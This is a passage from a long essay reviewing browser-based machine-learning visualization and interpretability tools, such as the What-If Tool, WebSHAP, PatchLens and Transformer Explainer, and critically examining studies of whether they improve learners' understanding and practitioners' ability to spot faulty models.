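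Two of the What-If Tool's notebook modes now depend on software or services that their makers have abandoned. TensorFlow has removed Estimators, and Google has replaced AI Platform with Vertex AI. The mode that uses a Python function is less likely to break because it doesn't require any particular framework. GAN Lab, also from 2018, is still online and needs only a host for its files and a browser that supports the features it uses. A research group with a temporary grant therefore has good reason to run its model in the browser if a small model will do.

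### Computing an explanation in the browser

WebSHAP, which Zijie Wang and Duen Horng Chau introduced in 2023, tries to bring some analysis like the What-If Tool's into the browser. It calculates SHAP values, a form of attribution that splits a prediction among the model's inputs. One intended use is to explain a loan decision on the applicant's own computer.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and age. Its average score is 0.30, and one applicant gets 0.70. With the applicant's income and other people's ages, the average score is 0.50. With the applicant's age and other people's incomes, it is 0.40. Adding the applicant's income raises the score by 0.20 if the age is unknown and by 0.30 if it is known. The SHAP value for income is the average of the two, 0.25. For age, the increases are 0.10 and 0.20, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the applicant's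 score and the average.

The work grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with the 14 features of the census data has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations of known and unknown features. Testing each one against 100 other people would take about 1.6 million predictions. WebSHAP estimates the values from a sample of the combinations, and it can use WebGL to speed up the calculation. This is practical for a small loan model but would be very slow for a language model with billions of weights.

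A loan applicant could use WebSHAP to get an explanation of their score without sending their income to a server. But the lender would have to make the model available in the browser, and the explanation would only describe how the model produced the score. It wouldn't show whether the decision was fair or whether earning more would make the applicant more likely to repay.

### Does the browser force a choice?

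Lincroft and colleagues write that they know of no other learning tool that combines live inference, the learner's own input and research-scale models, "because the browser forces the trade". PatchLens works in a browser, so they must mean that the obstacle is running the model on the learner's computer. They are clearly right about the 70-billion-weight Llama in their main example, because very few learners have a computer that could hold it and the download would be far too large for a lesson.

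The claim is less convincing for the smaller models that researchers also study. Lincroft and colleagues used a Llama model with eight billion weights in their first workshop, and the InTraVisTo experiment described earlier used Mistral 7B. At four bits per weight, each model takes up about four gigabytes. WebLLM, an open-source library for running language models through WebGPU, can run the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 in a browser if the computer is powerful enough.

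Browser software also supports designs newer than GPT-2. According to indepth.dev, version 4 of Transformers.js, another library for running models in web pages, has a rewritten WebGPU runtime and supports about 15 more model designs, including those of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. The library can perform the operations these designs need, but some of the models are too large for a laptop. The full DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 gigabytes at four bits each. Some versions of Qwen3 have fewer than a billion weights and are much more realistic for a web page.

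PatchLens has to run a model, read its activations at every layer and replace one of them during a run. Browser libraries are mostly set up to return a model's final output. Transformer Explainer shows that developers can get intermediate values out of a converted model, but to allow patching, they would also have to build in a way to insert a saved activation. This is a software problem that would take considerable work, and a larger computer wouldn't solve it.

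Cho and colleagues suggest running larger models in browsers by compressing them and making better use of WebAssembly. For a lesson about landmarks, though, an eight-billion-weight model would probably be enough, since it should output "Rome" when asked where the Colosseum is. Students could therefore run the same experiment in a browser version of PatchLens, without NDIF, if each had a few gigabytes of free graphics memory and could download the model before class.

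## Whether learners understand more

Moving PatchLens's model from a server to each student's browser would take a lot of work, which would be hard to justify if students learned just as much from a textbook chapter. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how tools like these affect their users. Their main results conflict, mostly because the studies measured different things. Someone can enjoy a tool without learning from it, be confident about an idea they have misunderstood, or pass a quiz and forget the answers within a week.

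### What people like

Cho and colleagues ran two studies of Transformer Explainer. The earlier one looked at participants' preferences rather than their knowledge. All 145 participants used both the tool and a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. Participants also enjoyed the tool more and were more likely to recommend it.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, also relied on opinions. They asked 31 graduate students to rate their new tool, NeuroViz, and six others.

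Like TensorFlow Playground, NeuroViz trains a small network in the browser, but it slows down each round of training. The user uploads a table of data or picks one, such as measurements of iris flowers from three species, then chooses the layers, activation function and learning rate. When training starts, green pulses travel forwards along the connections, and each neuron displays its activation, with the weighted sum behind it shown on hover. Red pulses then travel backwards from the output, and each weight changes only when a red pulse reaches it. In the earlier single-neuron example, the first weight would change from 0.5 to 0.512 when the red pulse arrived. NeuroViz staggers the updates as a teaching device, whereas an ordinary training program finishes backpropagation and then changes all the weights together.

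The students, who had all studied neural networks, spent five to seven minutes with each tool and then filled in questionnaires. Netron draws a model's structure from its file.

| Tool | Usability (SUS, 0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 81.0 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.8 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.2 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
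| Transformer Explainer | 66.9 | 2.15 | 3.89 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.5 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| GAN Lab | 64.9 | 2.19 | 3.82 |
| Netron | 59.8 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

Sharma and Rawassizadeh then tested NeuroViz against each of the other six tools. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tools were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. Making six comparisons raises the probability that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance, so the threshold needs to be stricter. With the Bonferroni correction, a researcher can either multiply each p-value by six and compare it with 0.05 or, equivalently, compare the original p-values with 0.05 / 6, about 0.0083.

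Sharma and Rawassizadeh did both. On usability, for example, the original p-value for NeuroViz against CNN Explainer was 0.0016, and the multiplied one was 0.0098. That is well below 0.05, but they compared it with 0.0083 and reported that it narrowly missed. Correcting once changes the results considerably:

| Measure | Tools NeuroViz beat, corrected twice | Tools NeuroViz beat, corrected once |
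|---|---|---|
| Usability | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6, adding CNN Explainer |
| Workload | None | 5 of 6, all but TensorFlow Playground |
| Trust | 1 of 6, Netron | 1 of 6, Netron |

The paper therefore understates how much better the students rated NeuroViz. But the students took no quiz, so the ratings can't show that anyone learned more from it. The ratings are also inconsistent. NeuroViz scored 15 points higher than CNN Explainer on usability, but the two tied for second place behind TensorFlow Playground when students ranked five of the tools for clarity. Sharma and Rawassizadeh collected the ratings for LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer in a separate phase, so those two comparisons are less direct.

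GAN Lab and CNN Explainer both scored slightly below the usual benchmark of 68. Six students named GAN Lab as the least effective tool, mostly because they found it hard to follow how the two networks compete, though five to seven minutes is very little time to learn that. The students already knew the material NeuroViz presents, so their scores are a poor guide to how beginners would do. One student said that "a newcomer wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on" without more guidance.

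### Quiz scores against a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues' second study did test understanding. They recruited 90 people online who were interested in how generative AI works but said they knew little about it. They randomly assigned each person to use Transformer Explainer, read Jay Alammar's illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or watch a popular 3Blue1Brown video series. The team cut irrelevant parts from the blog post and videos so that all three covered the same ideas and took about half an hour.

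Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory. The questions covered how the model generates text, its overall structure, embeddings, attention, the MLP, and settings such as temperature. Users of the tool answered 73.3% correctly on average, or about five of the seven. They scored significantly higher than each of the other two groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons).

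The tool's advantage varied by topic. Its users did better than the blog's readers on temperature and sampling (p = 0.011), and better than the video's viewers on the overall structure (p = 0.026). On attention, their lead over both groups fell just short of statistical significance. They did comparatively badly on the MLP, the one topic for which the tool has no interactive view. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage comes from the interactive parts. The result gives that view some support, but the MLP may simply be harder to understand, and one question on a topic is weak evidence for either explanation.

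The tests were one-sided, meaning they could only show that the tool was better, not that it was worse. This halves the p-value. The published figures appear to include a correction for making two comparisons. If so, two-sided tests would give a p-value of about 0.042 for the main result, which would still be significant, but only just. If the tests for single topics were also one-sided, the p-value for overall structure would rise to about 0.052 and no longer be significant.

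Participants took no test beforehand. Random assignment should make the groups equally knowledgeable on average, but with 30 people in each, one group may have known more at the start by chance. Cho and colleagues adjusted for how participants rated their own mathematical ability and familiarity with AI. That helps a little, although they had only admitted people who rated their familiarity with AI as low.

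A more serious problem is that they excluded 38 of the 128 people who started. To stay in, participants had to answer at least two of three easy questions about their own material, such as the range of the tool's temperature slider. They also had to study the material for more than five minutes and not rush the quiz. These checks are sensible for an online study, where some people click through for the money. But they relied on behaviour after random assignment, so who was excluded may have depended on which material each person received.

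In an invented example, two groups of 40 study equally good materials. In each group, 30 people try hard and get 73% right, and ten are careless and get 40%. If the checks remove all ten careless people from the first group and none from the second, the averages are 73% and 65%, and the first material looks better only because its checks were stricter. Cho and colleagues ended up with groups of equal size, but they don't say how many people they removed from each. A second analysis that included everyone who took the quiz would show how much the exclusions mattered.

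Even if the result holds, it doesn't isolate the effect of letting people run a model, because Transformer Explainer also differs from the blog post and the videos in its wording, pictures and order. Its users found the guided tour very helpful, and that tour consists largely of short texts in a sensible sequence. A well-written static page with the same structure might provide some of the same benefit.

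### The same article with and without its controls

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, came closer to isolating the effect of interactivity. They used four interactive articles from Google PAIR, the team behind the What-If Tool. The articles cover how a data set's creators influence its contents, how to measure diversity, how to measure fairness, and what language models learn from text. Of the 605 adults in the study, 200 used one of the articles, 201 read the same explanations as a PDF without the interactive parts, and 204 had no tutorial.

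Participants answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases in a pre-test and a post-test. For each case, they had to identify the likely problem and choose a remedy. In one case, a company screens job applications with a system trained on ten years of past résumés.

People who used the interactive articles often improved more than the other groups. On diversity, the share of correct remedies rose by 21 percentage points for people who used the interactive article, 12 for those who read the PDF and three for those with no tutorial. On fairness, it rose by 17 points with the interactive article and four with the PDF. But on data sets, PDF readers improved more at identifying the problem, by 33 points compared with 19 for users of the interactive article.

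Comparing p-values across groups is misleading here. Overall scores on data sets rose from 53% to 67% in the interactive group (p < 0.001) and from 46% to 58% in the group with no tutorial (p = 0.047). The first p-value is much smaller, but the gains are similar, at 14 and 12 percentage points. Only a direct comparison of the groups can show whether one format taught more than another.

Zhao and colleagues did this with a regression, which predicts each person's final score from their first score and their group. Leaving out the constant, the result was

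0.22 × first score − 0.01 × PDF − 0.04 × no tutorial,

where "PDF" is 1 for people who read the PDF and 0 for everyone else, and "no tutorial" works the same way. If two people began with the same score, the model expects the PDF's reader to finish one percentage point below the interactive article's reader, and someone with no tutorial to finish four points below. Neither difference is significant (p = 0.642 and p = 0.127). Allowing for the uncertainty, the data are compatible with anything from a seven-point disadvantage for the PDF to a five-point advantage.

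This result is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy across topics". On the topics people had studied, the interactive articles did not do significantly better than no article. The test may have been too crude to detect a modest benefit. It had very few questions on each topic, and people's first scores poorly predicted their second, which usually means that luck has a large effect on scores.

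Scores on the language-model topic fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suspect that the article gave learners a poor view of the model. Neither explanation accounts for the decline among people who had read nothing. A simpler explanation is that the second set of questions was harder. Similarly, easier questions or practice may explain part of the 12-point gain on data sets among people with no tutorial, and so part of the gains in the other groups.

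### Two interactive tools compared

Lincroft and colleagues tested whether people learn more about text generation by experimenting on a large model's internal states with PatchLens than by following GPT-2's design with Transformer Explainer. None of the 61 participants had a formal background in AI. Of these, 32 worked through a guided nine-unit activity in PatchLens, and the other 29 used Transformer Explainer. Because both groups used interactive tools, the study can't show whether such tools are better than reading.

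Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions. In one, a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, and the participant has to say what the 99% means. The right answer is that the model generated the figure in the same way as the rest of the sentence.

PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in Transformer Explainer's favour to 0.34 in PatchLens's. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 questions or more. Transformer Explainer may well teach more of what the quiz covered, or the tools could be about equal, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

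The estimate depended heavily on small decisions about which participants and questions to count. Lincroft and colleagues had excluded six people, most of them for changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified. Restoring these six cut the gap from 1.22 questions to 0.54. One quiz question used the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens activity doesn't. Dropping only that question cut the gap from 1.22 to 0.91. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 people, so their result could be just as sensitive to exclusions.

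The groups differed far more in what they tried. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Nine Transformer Explainer users ran no prompts, and nearly all the prompts the others ran extended the tool's default sentence. This is partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the learner runs a prompt, and each unit of the activity ends by suggesting that learners try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a complete example.

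Many of the new prompts were modelled on the experiments in the activity. One unit has a prompt in which the user is said to have named a favourite colour earlier, and the model has to fill it in. The model can only guess, because it has no information about the user beyond the prompt. A participant followed this with "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday", which is a good test of the same idea. Twelve people wrote factual prompts based on the landmark examples, and 14 invented arithmetic patterns. Both groups had a free text box. The new prompts suggest that people experiment more when a tool has given them an example of an experiment.

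The two groups also described different difficulties:

| Difficulty mentioned in written comments | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or using the controls | 34% | 10% |
| Interpreting the display | 38% | 24% |
| Technical terms or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Being confused | 6% | 34% |

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users had trouble with the interface, while Transformer Explainer users had trouble with the material. Users also rated PatchLens as less mentally demanding, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8 for Transformer Explainer. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because PatchLens avoids most technical terms and so gave its users little jargon to complain about. Someone who can't interpret a grid of layers and tokens has also arguably not understood the material, since the grid is meant to teach layers and tokens.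 The percentages also come from brief comments, which the two people classifying them often read differently before settling on a final version.

### Explaining a model's mistakes after training one

In Pope and Tedre's study, students trained small transformers on their own computers using the Little Language Machine, the web page described earlier. A student picks a collection of children's stories, the works of Shakespeare or a text of their own, and an indicator shows whether it is long enough for the chosen model. The untrained model produces random characters, but its output becomes more coherent within minutes. The student can stop training at any stage to try a prompt.

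Students in a first-year computing course at a Finnish university, which had not yet covered machine learning, used the page for homework. Before and after using it, they explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or nonsensical text. 162 students completed everything and agreed to take part in the research.

The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Misconceptions, such as the belief that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated English results into Finnish, fell from 37 mentions to 10. Students wrote their own explanations, which is harder than recognising one in a list, so their answers may reveal more about their thinking than a multiple-choice quiz would.

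But the study had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from training a model. Answering the same question twice, a week apart, gives people a reason to think about it or look it up, and the homework also required written reflections. A second group could have written the same reflections after reading two pages about training data.

The quality of the new explanations is also debatable. Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short, which is true of a model with a few million weights trained for ten minutes but is a poor explanation of why a large, thoroughly trained assistant invents a court case. In Lincroft and colleagues' quiz, the correct answer to that question is that the model predicts likely text the same way whether the result is true or false. One of the wrong options is that the model had learned the false fact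 from its training data. A student could count as improved in the Finnish study and then choose the wrong answer on the quiz. Conversely, many current assistants do search the web, so a student who blames a bad search isn't always mistaken.

### Feeling sure and being right

Three of these studies both tested people and asked them how well they understood, and in all three the self-assessments diverged from the test scores. In Cho and colleagues' study, people who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but scored lower on the quiz. One viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5 and then admitted, "I didn't really remember the details." Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding because viewers never have to produce the next step themselves.

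In Zhao and colleagues' study, people who used the interactive article on language models raised their rating of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. This was the largest rise among the four interactive articles, even though language models were the only topic on which scores fell. In the PatchLens study, the two groups felt almost equally able to explain the material, with average ratings of 3.45 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer, but the PatchLens group scored 57% on the quiz and the Transformer Explainer group scored 67%.

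Within each of Lincroft and colleagues' groups, people who rated themselves higher also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Self-ratings can thus help identify who in a class has understood and still fail to show which tool teaches better. If a tool made everyone feel one point more confident without teaching them anything, the most knowledgeable people would still give the highest ratings, but the tool would seem to teach well. This matters for GAN Lab and CNN Explainer because their makers' user studies relied on ratings, comments and observation instead of tests.

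Cho and colleagues hope that experimenting helps people judge their own understanding, because a wrong guess about temperature is obvious as soon as they move the slider. The PatchLens results don't fit this well. Its users ran far more experiments of their own, yet their ratings of their own understanding exceeded their scores on six of the nine learning objectives, compared with one of nine for Transformer Explainer. The comparison is rough because it treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as 50% correct. But an experiment only corrects people who have predicted its result, which someone who drags a cell just to see what happens hasn't done.

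### Why the findings point in different directions

Each study compared its tool with something different, and only two of the five covered enjoyment or ease of use, confidence and knowledge together:

| Tool studied | Compared with | Enjoyment or ease of use | Confidence | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainer (90 people) | Blog post and video | Better than both | Better than the blog post, level with the video | Better than both |
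| Google PAIR's articles (605) | PDF and no tutorial | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference on the topic studied |
| PatchLens (61) | Transformer Explainer | Less demanding, otherwise unclear | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| NeuroViz (31) | Six other tools | Better than most | Not compared | Not measured |
| Little Language Machine (162) | The same students beforehand | Not measured | Not measured | Explanations changed |

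Only the first two rows really conflict. Both studies compared an interactive tool with static material, but only Cho and colleagues found a difference in knowledge. They compared separately written materials, so Transformer Explainer may have done better because of clearer explanations or its guided tour, while Zhao and colleagues kept the explanations the same. The difference in topic may also matter. A slider shows directly how temperature changes a list of probabilities, but text may explain just as well as an interactive tool why ten years of biased hiring decisions make bad training data. Cho and colleagues' result might also shrink if they restored the people they excluded.

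A gap between enjoyment and test results also appears outside machine learning. *A Comparative Study of Static, Scrollytelling, and Chatbot Visualization Onboarding Techniques* (2026) compared ways of introducing designers to data visualisation. The designers found the interactive introductions more engaging than the static ones. They also scored slightly higher on quizzes after the interactive ones (4.76 against 4.48), but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08).

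### A week later, in front of a chatbot

None of the five studies tested anybody again after a deliberate delay. Cho and colleagues and Lincroft and colleagues both acknowledge that their quizzes came straight after the session, when people can answer from short-term memory. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) shows that a delayed test is practical even online. Its participants were contacted 24 hours later, because a night's sleep helps to separate what people retain from what they can recall only right after learning it. The quiz included questions about facts that the material had never mentioned, to which the right answer was "I have not seen this information before", and this discouraged people from guessing or looking things up.

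In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025), students who used the interactive platform Learn Your Way scored 9.2 out of 12 on an immediate test, against 8.2 for those who read a textbook. Three to seven days later, the platform group scored 4.7 out of 6 and the textbook group 4.0. Learn Your Way isn't a tool for seeing inside a model, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a benefit from interactive material can last at least a few days.

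Transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a new situation, is harder to test. Zhao and colleagues asked people about the three topics they had not studied. On three of the four topics, users of the interactive articles did about as well on these questions as on their own topic. The researchers count this as successful transfer, but people who had learned nothing could also do equally well on both. Their regression is more informative. Among people with the same score on their own topic, those who used an interactive article did significantly better on the other topics than those with no tutorial (p = 0.001), but not significantly better than those who read the PDF (p = 0.19). Oddly, the articles helped with topics they didn't cover but had no detectable effect on those they did. Perhaps people who had just spent time on an article took the final questions more seriously.

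The evidence is mixed on whether lessons about language models help people use chatbots more sensibly, which is what matters for most learners. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop used a language model more effectively for a science task than a control group. They were better at rewording their questions and judging the answers, according to Lincroft and colleagues' summary. The workshop taught practical habits as well as facts about how AI works. Lincroft and colleagues contrast it with an experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop students from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the correct ones. Knowing that a model predicts likely text may make people more suspicious in general without helping them tell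 which answers to doubt.

Designers could build some of this testing into the tools. *Beyond Average Gains* (2026), which is about learning algorithms from AI-generated visual explanations, recommends that learners predict the next step before seeing it, explain any mismatch, and later try a new problem without the AI's help. In Transformer Explainer, learners could have to guess how a higher temperature will change the least likely token's probability before they can move the slider. A week later, without the tool, they could explain why the same chatbot gave two different answers to one question.

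## Whether practitioners judge models better

A practitioner's judgement is easier to check than a learner's understanding. If an engineer using the What-If Tool suspects a fault, they can look in the code to see whether it is there. Wexler and colleagues describe three cases of real use, and in two of them a user checked a suspected fault this way.

### Two bugs and a police data set

One user, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company, wanted to know how each feature affected the number predicted by a model already in production. They loaded 2,000 random test records, edited some by hand, then opened the partial dependence plots. For one feature they expected to matter a lot, the line was flat for every record they looked at. They searched the surrounding code and found a bug that stopped the feature from reaching the model in production. The bug had gone unnoticed for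 some time, and the researcher fixed it.

Another user, a software engineer, compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's health measurement from an earlier one. The first version nearly always predicted higher values than the second. The engineer plotted the training data and saw that the later measurement was almost always higher than the earlier one, but only in the first version's data. The code that prepared this data had swapped the two measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data. "The model was just solving a different problem," the engineer said. Wexler and colleagues don't report what the engineer changed afterwards.

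The third case involved MIT students on an information policy course. They took records of more than 150,000 stops by Boston police between 2011 and 2015 and trained a linear model on a sample of them to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. The students noticed the role of the officer involved when they looked at the nearest counterfactuals. They concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race, which they hadn't expected. Using the equal opportunity setting, they also concluded that being Asian was a significant disadvantage and being Black a slight one.

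This last conclusion is less certain than the findings about the two bugs. Equal opportunity treats the recorded answers as correct, but here those answers are the officers' own decisions. The measure can show how closely the model copies those decisions for each group, but not whether the officers searched people fairly.

### What the success stories leave out

All three accounts come from the What-If Tool's makers. That matters little for the two bugs, which were in the code regardless of anyone's opinion of the tool. The cases are good evidence that the tool can help people find real faults they had missed.

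They don't show how often this happens. Other users may have inspected a broken model and found nothing, or spent a day investigating a suspicious plot that turned out to be harmless. Wexler and colleagues also held a workshop for five novices who used their own data, and another at Harvard for more than 70 people, but they don't report how many faults either group found or missed.

The users also may not have needed this tool. A few lines of code that changed one feature and reran the model would have exposed the first bug, and an ordinary scatter plot would have exposed the second. But nobody had run those checks, and a tool that makes them easy enough for people to try is useful even if a programmer could do the same things without it.

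*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including software, checklists and workshop guides. Most evaluations tested whether people could use the tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using the tool and its intended result. They chose the tools for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field.

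*Visual Auditor* (2022) presents a browser tool for finding groups on which a model performs badly. It includes a typical small study, in which four data scientists and engineers each tried the tool for an hour and all wanted to use it again. Their wish to use it again is not evidence that they would catch more faults with it.

### Eleven data scientists and a faulty census

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) gives the main reason to doubt that such tools improve people's judgement. It tested two tools, neither of which was the What-If Tool. The first was InterpretML's version of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a user can inspect every curve. The second was a package that calculates SHAP values, the attributions described earlier, for a model built from many decision trees. Both rank the features by importance,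 plot the effect of a single feature, and break down individual predictions.

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they regularly ran into, then built six of these problems into a study based on the 1994 census data, which the What-If Tool's walkthrough also uses. Eleven of the company's data scientists each received a notebook with the data, a trained model, one of the two tools and a printed tutorial.

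| Problem | What the participants were given | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38, the average, in place of the real age for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types of work | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours lumped into four bands | 3 of 11 |
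| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems. This figure overstates how well they did, because the questions hinted at the last two problems, and Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as a detection. For the four problems in the data, participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

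The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. One participant noticed that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, wasn't sure why, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the SHAP chart about age, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test and the chart used the same corrupted ages, so they were bound to agree. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two participants, however, largely stopped relying on their tool when it didn't explain things as clearly as they had expected.

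### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. These participants saw fixed charts and couldn't explore the data themselves. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in some of the charts so the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the whole survey, only about a third of participants gave the model a neutral or low rating for deployment.

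Few participants understood the charts. For the chart that breaks down a single prediction, 5.6% could accurately explain what the score axis meant, compared with 1.9% for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half misunderstood the axes completely, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers.

GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. But the two tools explained different models, so the charts may not be the only reason for the difference.

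These results are worrying, but they don't show that the tools made anyone's judgement worse. Neither study had a group without an interpretability tool, and data scientists with only the raw data and an accuracy figure might have noticed even fewer problems. Every participant also received a faulty data set, so someone who distrusts all models would have appeared to judge them very well.

### How far this applies to the What-If Tool

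Some of the confusion came from the units. SHAP charts can show contributions in log-odds, a transformed probability, whereas the What-If Tool's partial dependence plots show the model's score, with a line at the threshold. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants said it was hard to evaluate a tool's output without a hypothesis, and asked whether the tool could respond once they had one. In the What-If Tool, a user who wonders about the spike can change someone's age from 37 to 38 and see the score jump.

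But they would first have to suspect that something happens at 38, and the default display might hide it. The walkthrough's age plot has points at about 35 and 41 but none between them. The histogram of ages has only ten bars, so the extra 38-year-olds would be in the same bar as people of similar ages.

The habit of explaining away a strange result doesn't depend on the type of chart, so it probably affects What-If Tool users too. How well they know the model may matter more. The researcher who found the flat line knew which feature should have mattered and was surprised when it didn't. Kaur and colleagues' 11 participants mostly didn't know the census data, and almost any pattern can seem plausible in unfamiliar data. Their study may therefore underestimate how well people inspect their own models, although people who have spent months on a model may be reluctant to believe it is broken.

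Research on other explanation methods has had mixed results. A review by Lincroft and colleagues reports that explanations help people trust language models to the right degree in some studies and make them too trusting in others. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing too much of a model's workings could make people more likely to follow its mistakes, apparently because the information overwhelmed them.

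### Finding a fairness score is not judging fairness

*FairSight* (2019) compared the What-If Tool with the FairSight tool, which ranks candidates and measures bias at several stages, from the input data to the final ranking. Twenty people, most of them graduate students who knew some machine learning, used both tools on a loan data set, with the goal of protecting women from discrimination. They had a 25-minute tutorial and 15 minutes to explore.

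The researchers then asked 15 questions, nine of which could be answered with the What-If Tool. On those nine, participants were right 80% of the time with the What-If Tool and 95% with FairSight. They also rated FairSight as easier to understand and more useful. The What-If Tool did relatively well at explaining individual cases through counterfactuals and partial dependence plots, but poorly at comparing several results.

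FairSight's developers ran the study and based the questions on their own framework, which gave their tool an advantage. More importantly, an answer counted as correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information on the screen. For example, participants had to say whether they could quantify the fairness of the outcome, and "a fairness score of 0.85" would have been a correct answer. Someone could give that answer without knowing whether 0.85 is acceptable, whether the score measures the right kind of fairness or what to do about it. The study therefore measured how easily people find information in the two tools rather than how well they judge models.

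*Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) describes how 20 practitioners used fairness toolkits, which are collections of code for measuring and reducing unfairness, to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced their decisions, but the practitioners had many criticisms of how the toolkits presented results. People who rely heavily on badly presented results may make worse decisions than they would have made without a toolkit.

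*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) draws on think-aloud sessions with 11 practitioners using Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, and on a follow-up survey. It identifies ways toolkits could better meet practitioners' needs and help people use them effectively and responsibly. Both toolkits require programming, which the What-If Tool largely avoids, but its users still have to choose a definition of fairness, and the graphical interface doesn't make that choice easier.

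### Would guidance, warnings or training help?

Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that explanations alone don't stop people from misreading these displays. Their participants had a tutorial that described the charts, and most still misread them. An explanation next to the chart might work better, since a printed tutorial is easy to skim and forget. Wexler and colleagues put extensive explanations inside the What-If Tool because many users were seeing partial dependence plots and counterfactuals for the first time, but they don't report whether the explanations prevented any mistakes.

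A warning could also point out a problem in the particular result on the screen. The What-If Tool could shade the parts of a partial dependence plot where the data include very few people, or mark an accuracy figure based on only 25 people. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024) applies this idea to notebooks, with notifications that alert data scientists to fairness and bias issues as they work. But warnings can only cover problems that designers have anticipated, and people may start to ignore them if too many are trivial. A sensible test would therefore also check whether people who receive warnings become less careful about problems the warnings don't cover.

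Some What-If Tool users wanted the software to search for outliers and badly served groups automatically. This would save time and might find combinations nobody would think to check. But researchers who compared an automated tool with an interactive one warned that automation might leave users with a poorer understanding because they explore less. Berman and colleagues included this evaluation in their review.

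There is some indirect evidence that training helps. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the faulty model. But experience isn't the same as taking a course, and it didn't always help. One participant with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the scrambled charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

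Kaur and colleagues also want tools to slow people down, because attractive charts seem to encourage quick decisions. The What-If Tool could ask users to write down what they expect before it draws a plot. The researcher with the flat line had an expectation without being prompted. For people who don't, writing down a guess might make a surprising result harder to explain away, but this needs testing.

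### Faults found, false alarms and decisions changed

A fair test would randomly assign practitioners to work with the tool or with only their usual methods, and have them judge models with known faults. It would also need sound models, because a tool that makes people more suspicious will help them find more faults even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

Suppose each group inspects the same 100 models, ten of which have a serious fault. The numbers are invented.

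| | Faulty models flagged, of 10 | Sound models flagged, of 90 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| Usual methods | 6 | 9 | 40% |

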